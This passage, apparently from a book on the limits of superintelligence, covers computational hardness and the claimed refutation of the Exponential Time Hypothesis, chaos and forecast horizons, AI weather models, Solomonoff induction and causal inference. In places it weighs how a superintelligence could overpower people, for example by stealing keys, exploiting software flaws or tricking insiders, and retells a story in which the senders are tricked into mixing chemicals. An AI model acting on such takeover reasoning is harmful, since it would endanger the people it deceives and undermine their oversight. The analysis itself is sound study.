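The independent writer Gwern Branwen criticised a general version of this mistake in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014). Some sceptics reason that many important problems become exponentially harder as they grow, for an AI as much as for people, so an AI could never do much better than people.

Branwen replies that the theorems hold only under conditions that an AI can often avoid. It can accept an approximate answer or one that is only probably right, or replace the problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. It can also use far more computing power than a person. Even where the growth in required computation is unavoidable, a small advantage can decide a contest, and small advantages can add up over many tasks and many copies of the AI.

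This argument refutes the claim that complexity keeps AI near human level. The strongest objection to it is that some problems are also hard in the typical case and have no useful approximate answer. Cryptographers look for such problems. A guess that gets 255 bits of a 256-bit key right will not decrypt the message, and a good cipher gives no sign that the guess was close. Even if eight million H100 chips could each test 10¹⁵ keys a second, far more than they can, trying every key would take about 5 × 10⁴⁷ years.

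Some planning problems are also hard to solve. One is deciding where to place a set of facilities, such as the departments of a hospital, so that people and goods travel as little as possible between them. In 2000 Kurt Anstreicher and colleagues proved which layout was best for a well-known case with just 30 facilities, using a network that averaged about 650 computers for about a week. By contrast, a travelling-salesman problem with 30 cities can be solved in a fraction of a second. In the worst case, planning is even harder when the planner can see only part of the situation.

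Planning supports the objection less well than codes do. Rules of thumb had already produced the best layout for the 30 facilities, and only the proof that it was the best was missing. A superintelligence planning a factory or a military campaign would rarely need such a proof. Codes do protect people, but only against an attacker who has to break them. Thieves usually steal the key, exploit a mistake in the software or trick someone who has access, and a superintelligence could do the same.

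### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Claims that a problem will stay hard mostly rest on conjectures. One of the most widely used was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem whose input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. ETH states that for some constant c greater than zero, no method can solve 3-SAT in about 2ᶜⁿ steps. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that refuting ETH requires showing that such a method exists for every c, however small.

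Genewein and colleagues list "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) among AI's recent achievements. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs on 26 October 2026. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it a day later with Lean, which verifies each step of a formal proof. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent review, but wrote that their participation should not count as certification.

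The refutation is very probably correct, though that review does not appear to have published a verdict. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast". He also noted that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. The result that OpenAI checked in Lean is slightly weaker than the one in its paper, but it is still enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. By November some specialists were treating the matter as settled, including Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), who titled their paper *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Others still wrote of a claim.

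Even a correct refutation would not show that P equals NP. The new methods take 2 to the power of roughly c × n log log n/√(log n) steps, where c is a constant. That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If c were 1, the exponent for a million variables would fall from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. An efficient method taking n³ steps would have an exponent of about 60.

Brunner and colleagues point out that the new methods do not refute an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, though P = NP would. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power of n⁰·⁹⁹ steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. The researchers also show that many results derived from ETH still hold with slightly weaker bounds. The new methods do not automatically speed up every other hard problem, either. *Monotone Local Search with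 Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected network. A natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel the gain.

The new method has brought no practical gain so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, estimates how many variables a problem must have before the method beats the best older ones. Even after Majdoddin's improvements, the estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables, a number with more than two billion digits. For an easier version with as many conditions as variables, it is about 2⁴²⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

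Like Kelvin's limit on the age of the Sun, ETH was accepted because nobody had found a way around it, though Williams had publicly doubted it for years. The halting theorem is more secure because it has been proven. AI may also turn some conjectured limits into proven ones. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P differs from NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the result does not imply P ≠ NP, but that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

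NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the refutation of ETH does not directly break any encryption in use. Other discoveries might do so. In November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about unpublished results that would be dangerous to release. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, carried reports that Anthropic's models had found theoretical flaws in codes meant to resist quantum computers. It also carried a story, labelled as rumour, that American intelligence officials had warned companies about an unpublished AI discovery. None of this establishes that anyone can break a cipher in practice. But an attacker would need only a shortcut for the particular problem a cipher depends on, even if P does not equal NP, and no one has proved that such shortcuts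 do not exist for the ciphers in everyday use.

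## How far ahead the future can be predicted

A forecast can fail even when the rules are simple and the computation is easy, because measurements are never exact. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson answer that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present allows approximate forecasts for only a limited time.

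### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A chaotic system is one in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the first measurement is off by δ₀ and the error doubles every D seconds. After n doublings the error is 2ⁿδ₀. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, the time until then, called the forecast horizon, is

T = D × log₂(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds 3.3 doubling times to the horizon. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the horizon by ten days.

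*Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a 2020 conference paper, gives the example of an object whose position each second is the square of its last position, minus 1.9. With a starting error of one ångström, about the width of an atom, a forecast holds for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times finer extends it to 74 seconds. Even at the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which the paper treats as the finest measurement possible, the forecast lasts only about three times as long as the first. For three bodies attracting each other by gravity, a similar improvement extends the forecast from about half an hour to just under three hours.

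The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. Its arithmetic about prediction horizons is correct, but its conclusion about planning also assumes that what a planner can achieve depends on how far ahead it can forecast. Pinball is a good test of that assumption.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) analysed a simplified pinball game on a level, frictionless table. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with 5-centimetre gaps between them. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

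Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces directions that differ by at least d/R radians. The bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 centimetres, and a ball aimed at the middle of a disk may miss it completely.

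| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 4 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| The width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) | 12 |
| The quantum limit for an 80-gram ball (about 10⁻¹⁷ metres) | 22 |

The width of an atom is a practical limit on how precisely the ball can be placed, since the ball and the disks consist of atoms that jiggle with heat. Heninger attributes this limit to quantum mechanics, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the quantum limit on knowing position and momentum together, restricts heavy objects far less than light ones. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, it allows a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Quantum uncertainty sets the final limit on prediction, ten bounces after the practical one. Beyond it, even a perfect calculation would give only probabilities for the ball's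 position, spread across the whole table.

### Weather beyond two weeks

Weather is the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to forecast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later estimates were slightly longer. In 2019 one group calculated that reducing the error in the starting data to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Experiments with finer models gave 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

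In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that no instrument could overcome the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Small eddies in the air change faster than large ones, and an error in a small eddy spreads to the larger ones around it, so measuring finer detail adds less and less time to the forecast. Under the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest eddy that instruments can detect adds about 0.63 times as much time as the halving before. Infinitely many halvings would add only 2.7 times as much as the first. Meteorologists sometimes call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which better measurement always extends the forecast a little.

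AI models have recently transformed weather forecasting. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that these models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather, and that the best of them beat physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead while running 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting data to make each forecast fit better, keeping the changes about as large as the usual errors in such data. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error on average, and the least improved had 77% less. They fitted 61 of the forecasts over a longer window of 32 days. These stayed useful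 by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the weather that followed. When the researchers put the adjusted data into a different AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four. Many of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) got a similar improvement by adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting data, which confirmed how hard it is to separate errors in the model from errors in the data. They then adjusted GraphCast and the data together, accepting a change to the data only if it helped both models. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, so the accepted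 changes are more likely to correct real errors in the measured weather.

It is also unclear whether AI weather models reproduce the growth of small errors at all. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny differences in the starting data did not grow rapidly in Pangu-Weather, although they do in physics-based models. In 2026 the pair found the same problem in AI models of several other designs. Chen and colleagues compared 50 forecasts from each of four newer models, all starting from one day in June 2021. Errors spread to larger scales much as expected, but the models reproduced the fast early growth of the smallest errors poorly. One starting date is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the earlier work.

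Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the gap to the training data, which leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, forecast them about seven times as accurately as models trained on everything, but showed no butterfly effect. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather. Error growth was more realistic in the version with a one-hour time step than in the 24-hour version, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Part of that drop may instead come from having to run the one-hour version 24 times to cover a day, which adds some error each time.

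An AI model trained to run the weather backwards was skilful for 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible, because reversing friction and mixing makes tiny errors grow very rapidly. AI models therefore seem to have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one, so a long forecast horizon in such a model is weak evidence that the real atmosphere can be predicted that far ahead.

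Vonich and Hakim reasonably reply that they compared GraphCast with real weather, not with another run of the same model. If small errors always ruined the large patterns within two weeks, no starting state should have produced a forecast that tracked the real atmosphere for a month. They also had little room to force a fit, because they could adjust only 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match. They suspect that small-scale errors affect large patterns only weakly. To confirm this, someone would have to find good starting states without seeing the outcome.

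Real weather forecasts beyond two weeks are still poor. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) describes AI forecasts that drift towards smoothed maps, hardly better than the seasonal average. Slowly changing parts of the climate system, such as the ocean, can make some variables predictable for longer in some regions. A superintelligence with better instruments might extend daily forecasts by several days, or by a couple of weeks if Vonich and Hakim are right.

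A machine that cannot forecast the weather on a given afternoon in Paris three months ahead could still estimate how often it rains there at that time of year. Heninger and Johnson explain that the statistics of a chaotic system often stay predictable after individual events no longer are. This does not always help, because some systems switch unpredictably between several patterns of behaviour, each with its own statistics. Current AI weather models can also get the statistics wrong for less fundamental reasons. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, and some runs became unstable, some drifted and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

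### Control without a long forecast

Heninger drew the broader conclusion from pinball that players who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. His own description of expert play undermines this. Professionals avoid the disks by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it, so they seldom need to know where it would go after 12 bounces. Heninger treats this as players accepting a limit in one part of the table and improving elsewhere. But the aim of the game is a high score, and his calculation does not limit how high players can score.

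Some unstable systems can be controlled without predicting them far ahead. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot up and down fast enough will hold it upright. In 1993 David Acheson and Tom Mullin held three linked rods upright this way. The shaking requires no forecast. A person balancing a broomstick on one hand needs only a very short one, enough to see which way the stick is tipping and move before it tips far. With each new look, the person replaces the old prediction before its error grows much, so a machine that measures and reacts quickly can also manage with crude predictions.

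The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly hoped to control the weather. In a remark attributed to him, he said that people will predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who recalled these hopes in a 1988 book, thought they had failed because the weather is chaotic, and a nudge to a chaotic system usually just produces different chaos. Two years later, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold some chaotic systems close to a regular motion, and experimenters soon did this with a metal ribbon in a magnetic field.

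Dyson's objection is still a serious one for the atmosphere. A controller has to measure often and act before errors grow. This is easy with a ribbon on a laboratory bench, but for the weather it would take sensors and powerful machinery across much of the planet. Because the atmosphere is so sensitive, a small push can have large effects, but nobody could predict them beyond the forecast horizon or tell whether a given push would prevent a storm or cause one.

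Planners can often avoid depending on what they cannot predict. In early 1944 Allied commanders could not know the June weather in the English Channel, so they prepared a force that could sail on any of several dates. General Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day when his forecasters warned of a storm. A superintelligence could likewise wait for good conditions, keep reserves, or try many plans at once that each need few resources and continue with those that worked.

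Chaos rules out some feats at any level of intelligence. No machine could forecast next year's weather day by day, or aim a pinball through 30 bounces between the disks. A plan that needs such a forecast and can't be corrected along the way would fail for a superintelligence as it would for a person. Yet a superintelligence could still be much better than people at reaching its goals. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* itself gives the example of a machine that dominates trading because it predicts share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals. How much limited foresight would protect people is a separate question, since they would have to plan under the same limits.

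### Forecasting human affairs

Nobody has reliable equations for a society, or has measured how quickly errors about its future double, so the formula for the horizon can't be used to calculate how many years ahead a society can be predicted. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that forecasts of human behaviour lose accuracy with time, but argues that people may be far from the limit. He reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters are among those who perform well, and stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers are among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and quickly learn whether they were right. Where people do badly for lack of such feedback, an AI that learned from many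 more cases might do much better.

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting events over weeks and months. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with members of the public and with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, which was already ahead of the public. Extending the trend, it expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025 a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup,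 a contest to forecast 60 events. AI models have become much stronger since then, and the best AI forecasters may well have overtaken the best people.

But even a clear win at this range would be weak evidence that an AI could forecast decades ahead. Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts over some twenty years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. An AI could do better, but this would be hard to show. Developers can score thousands of forecasts about next month and use the results to improve a system, but they can't score a forecast about 2056 until 2056. Testing a system on past events is an imperfect substitute, because its training data may already contain the outcomes.

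Small accidents can also grow in societies. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people chose among 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers split some participants into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. Every group started with no downloads, but different songs became hits in each. Songs that people liked when choosing alone rarely did very badly, and songs they disliked rarely did very well, but the rest could do well or badly. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of the songs and of average taste could not have named the hits.

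New knowledge makes the distant future even harder to foresee. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will later discover, and that because discoveries shape history, nobody can predict its course either. This applies to a superintelligence too, because if it could describe in detail today a theory it will invent in 2050, it would already have invented the theory. If it expects to make many discoveries, or to compete with other machines that do, its own future may be harder to foresee than the slower history of people without such machines.

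Some features of societies change slowly enough to forecast. Everyone who will be 50 in 2056 is already an adult, so demographers can estimate their number fairly well, barring a catastrophe. Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

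## What can be learned from little evidence, and from watching alone

Forecasting something requires knowing the rules by which it changes. People usually learn those rules from many observations and experiments, but a superintelligence might need far fewer. The best-known claim about how few comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story, stars across the sky brighten or dim, one each second, and people realise that they are receiving a picture one bit at a time. The picture has about 4.2 million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive. The next one comes ten years later. People in this world have an average IQ of 140. They study each picture for the whole decade, and by the fifth picture their physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

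Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He did not claim that it would conclude the theory was true. Newton's theory might rank higher, but Einstein's would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". Inventing a theory can take very little evidence. As Yudkowsky notes, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry that general relativity uses before Einstein needed it.

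In 2023 titotal, the physicist who criticised the diamondoid bacteria, argued against a stronger reading. In that reading, the machine would give a high probability to Newton's theory after three frames, and a decent probability to Einstein's after one frame of an apple and one of some grass. He thought only knowledge the machine could use should count.

He agreed that the first frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its middle move further across the image than points near its edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can reveal acceleration. Later frames mostly repeat information from the earlier ones.

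But the frames would not show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because he forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The machine would see two apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. Many other theories fit the frames, such as that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture some 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it.

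Telling Einstein's theory apart from Newton's is harder still. For a falling apple, their predictions differ by at most about one part in a billion, or a nanometre over a one-metre drop. Astronomers first saw the difference in the orbit of Mercury, where it amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also revealed that the apple and grass in his example pictures were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory.

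More thinking would not help, because of how evidence changes the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the frames under Einstein ÷ probability of the frames under Newton)

If both theories give the frames the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change. Any preference between the theories must come from something else, such as simplicity. A commenter on titotal's post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* suggested that Einstein's theory might be at least as simple as Newton's to a mind that knew its geometry well. titotal accepted this for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but not for a machine with three frames.

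Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky wrote that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. titotal objects that almost nothing in an ordinary video correlates with the difference between Newton and Einstein, and the physics supports this objection. Even in Yudkowsky's story, people need more than pictures to win. They also read the senders' physics papers and trick someone on the other side into mixing chemicals for them.

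### The best possible learner

Yudkowsky measured his fictional physicists against Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The ideal learner considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that hypothesis. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. If the house numbers on a street begin 3, 5, 7, the next could be 9 (odd numbers) or 11 (primes). The learner considers both but favours 9, because a program for odd numbers is shorter. If the next number is 11, the learner rules out the odd-number hypothesis.

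To predict, the learner adds up the predictions of all its hypotheses, each multiplied by its current weight. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this works remarkably well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound as

total expected error ≤ K × ln 2

where K now belongs to the process that really produces the data. The error is the squared gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, added up over all predictions, however many there are. If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total never exceeds 693. Over a million predictions, that is less than 0.0007 each.

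The bound compares the learner with someone who knows the true process but not the future. If the data are tosses of a fair coin, the learner comes to assign heads a probability of 50% and never does better. The bound also doesn't guarantee good predictions early on, and the first 300 in the example could all be badly wrong.

With little data, the result also depends on the programming language that defines K. Anyone can invent a language in which some complicated theory takes a single bit. Because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, but it could matter a great deal after three frames. Another commenter on titotal's post pointed out that the laws of physics are only a small part of any hypothesis about a video, because the program must also specify a camera, a planet and an apple, and how they produce the pixels. That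 probably takes far more bits than the laws, so the learner might prefer more complicated laws that are easier to connect to the picture.

Under this theory, Yudkowsky's literal claim is true but weak, because the ideal learner's hypotheses include every computable theory, including general relativity, before it sees a single frame.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, turns the ideal predictor into an agent. It receives observations and a numerical reward, and considers every computable environment that could have produced them. For each possible plan, it calculates the expected total reward in each environment and averages these totals using the simplicity weights, updated on what it has seen. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and calculates again. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI needs no separate instruction to be curious.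 It experiments when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later, and not otherwise. AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, though a specialist can beat it in a particular environment.

No computer can run either ideal. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and the halting problem means no general method can identify the ones that will never produce an answer. A computer can get closer by running more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how close it is. Researchers have built approximations of AIXI that learn simple games, but straightforward versions need enormous increases in computing power for small gains.

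Any real superintelligence would therefore be an approximation, and the guarantee weakens for approximations. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors that fall short of the ideal by a small amount η, measured in bits of extra loss. The extra prediction error is only about η when averaged over all processes, but for a particular process it can be as large as roughly η × 2ᴷ, which is about a billion if η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 40. The proof uses a predictor that does well almost everywhere but guesses at random after one rare opening sequence. A process that always starts with this sequence triggers the flaw every time. Not every approximation has such a flaw, but good average performance cannot rule one out, and a scientist exploring new physics is more likely than most to encounter something rare.

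These results allow for learners much better than people. Nobody supposes that human scientists get close to Solomonoff's bound, and Yudkowsky would bet that no superintelligence will either. But even the ideal learner cannot extract information that its data do not contain. If two explanations predict exactly the same observations, it never changes their relative probabilities. Such pairs are common in questions about cause and effect.

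### Watching and intervening

Suppose a survey records whether people exercise (X) and whether they sleep well (Y). Half of them exercise and half sleep well. The two answers agree 80% of the time, so 40% of people do both, 40% do neither, and 10% fall into each mixed group. Three explanations fit:

| Explanation | X and Y agree in the survey | Y is "yes" after someone sets X to "yes" | X is "yes" after someone sets Y to "yes" |
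|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Something else causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, suppose a coin toss determines whether a person exercises, and their sleep then matches with 80% probability. In the second, the coin determines sleep, and exercise matches it with the same probability. In the third, the coin determines something the survey left out, such as whether the person has a relaxed job. People with relaxed jobs exercise and the others don't, and sleep matches the job with 80% probability.

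Because all three explanations produce the same table of answers, surveying a billion more people would only measure the 80% more precisely. A small experiment can tell them apart by intervening, which means setting one variable and watching the other. If good sleep causes exercise, then making people exercise does nothing for their sleep, and half still sleep well. If exercise causes good sleep, then when 25 randomly chosen people are made to exercise, about 20 of them will typically sleep well. That result is over 100 times as likely if exercise causes good sleep as it is under either of the other two explanations.

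The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes P(Y | X) from P(Y | do(X)). The first is the probability of Y among people who happen to have X, and the second is the probability of Y when someone sets X. He sorts questions into three levels: what goes with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes an observation as an intervention that changes nothing.

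In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem for structural causal models, which give each variable a rule that determines its value from other variables and from chance. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the result, for almost all such models, observational data do not determine the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals. "Almost all" here means that a model picked at random would be an exception with probability zero.

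Experiments also leave some questions unanswered. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure some people and harm just as many others. The trial's averages would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether a particular patient who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it.

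Long records of decisions also do not settle what would have happened under different decisions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves this for sequences of actions, such as the treatments a patient receives over several weeks. If doctors sometimes departed from a plan, the records are compatible with more than one answer about how patients would fare if everyone followed it, because the patients who did not receive the plan might have responded differently from those who did.

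A superintelligence could still guess which causal explanation is right. If one were much simpler than its rivals, Solomonoff's learner would favour it and would often be right. In the exercise example, though, the first two explanations are mirror images and need programs of equal length, so simplicity gives no reason to choose between them.

### When watching is enough

The theorem applies when no assumptions are added to the data. People do learn causes by watching, but Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, stress that this takes more assumptions than finding associations does. In the exercise example, two assumptions would be enough. If sleep cannot affect exercise and nothing else affects both, the 80% in the survey is also the figure we would get by intervening.

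If something else does affect both and the survey has recorded it, an analyst can correct for it. She compares exercisers with non-exercisers among people with relaxed jobs, does the same among people with stressful jobs, and averages the two results, weighting each by how common that kind of job is. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives methods that use a diagram of which variables may affect which to determine whether the data are sufficient and, if so, produce the formula. A machine could apply such methods far faster than a statistician, but it would still need the diagram first.

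Sometimes chance assigns people to groups much as an experimenter would. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted men by a lottery of birth dates. Men with unlucky dates were otherwise much like the rest, so the economist Joshua Angrist could use the lottery to estimate how military service affected later earnings. He found that in the early 1980s white veterans earned about 15% less than they would have otherwise. Other methods rely on the shape of the data, because in some systems random variation leaves different traces depending on which variable is the cause.

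Observation can also make a rival explanation implausible without ruling it out. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some gene might make people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of such a gene. A superintelligence could produce many arguments like Cornfield's, and many seemingly open causal questions may already have an answer of this kind.

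Other data sets will not contain enough information for a superintelligent AI to work out the answer. Hospitals hold an enormous number of health records, but each record depends both on the patient's body and on what the staff chose to test, treat and write down. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) shows that, under its model of how records arise, the data do not determine how the underlying biology leads to outcomes at each hospital, so the effect of changing that biology cannot be learned from them either.

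### Existing data and new experiments

A real AI would start with much more than a webcam. Today's language models learn from text that reports the results of a vast number of experiments, so they have indirect access to interventions that people made. General relativity drew mainly on results that physicists already had, including the odd orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had known of since 1859. A superintelligence with the same papers might well have found the theory years before Einstein did.

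*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what superintelligence could not answer, separates questions that need a better idea from those that need information that was never recorded or no longer exists. Existing data could yield many discoveries of the first kind, such as unnoticed objects in old images, links between papers that no one has read together, and consequences of known laws. In January 2026, for example, the European Space Agency announced that two of its astronomers had used an AI tool to search nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. In two and a half days, the tool helped them find more than 1,300 odd-looking objects, including merging galaxies and gravitational lenses. Over 800 of these had never appeared in the scientific literature.

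New experiments are necessary when the answer depends on something that nobody has done, or when rival theories differ only under conditions that nobody has measured. For example, the company Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to choose the protein that it blocks, but doctors still had to give the drug to patients to find out whether it helped them. In a trial of 71 people, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The trial was too small to prove that the drug works, but no existing record could have contained even this much evidence, because no patient had taken the drug before.

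*The Structure of Opacity* argues that a drug's effect often has to be observed because it depends on feedback throughout the body. Even a superintelligence with good models of the body would need results from real patients to know which models to trust. How much the need for experiments slows it down depends partly on how long they take and partly on what it can change. It would need laboratories and patients to test a new drug, but an AI that can run code can test software as often as it likes, and one that talks to millions of people can try different messages and compare the replies.

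## How fast a fast mind could change a slow world

Thinking faster does not make cells divide or concrete set any sooner. How much these delays would hold back a superintelligence depends on how much of its work requires waiting for such processes, and on whether it can find ways to wait less.

### Thinking faster than the world moves

Sotala summarises the three types of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans, and in the simplest case it has the same thoughts a person would, only sooner. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter.

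To a speed superintelligence, outside events would seem slow. A cup that falls off a table hits the floor after about 0.4 seconds, which would seem like more than an hour to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario of Hutter's in which AIs live in a simulated world that keeps getting faster. The only change the AIs notice might be that the physical world outside seems to slow down.

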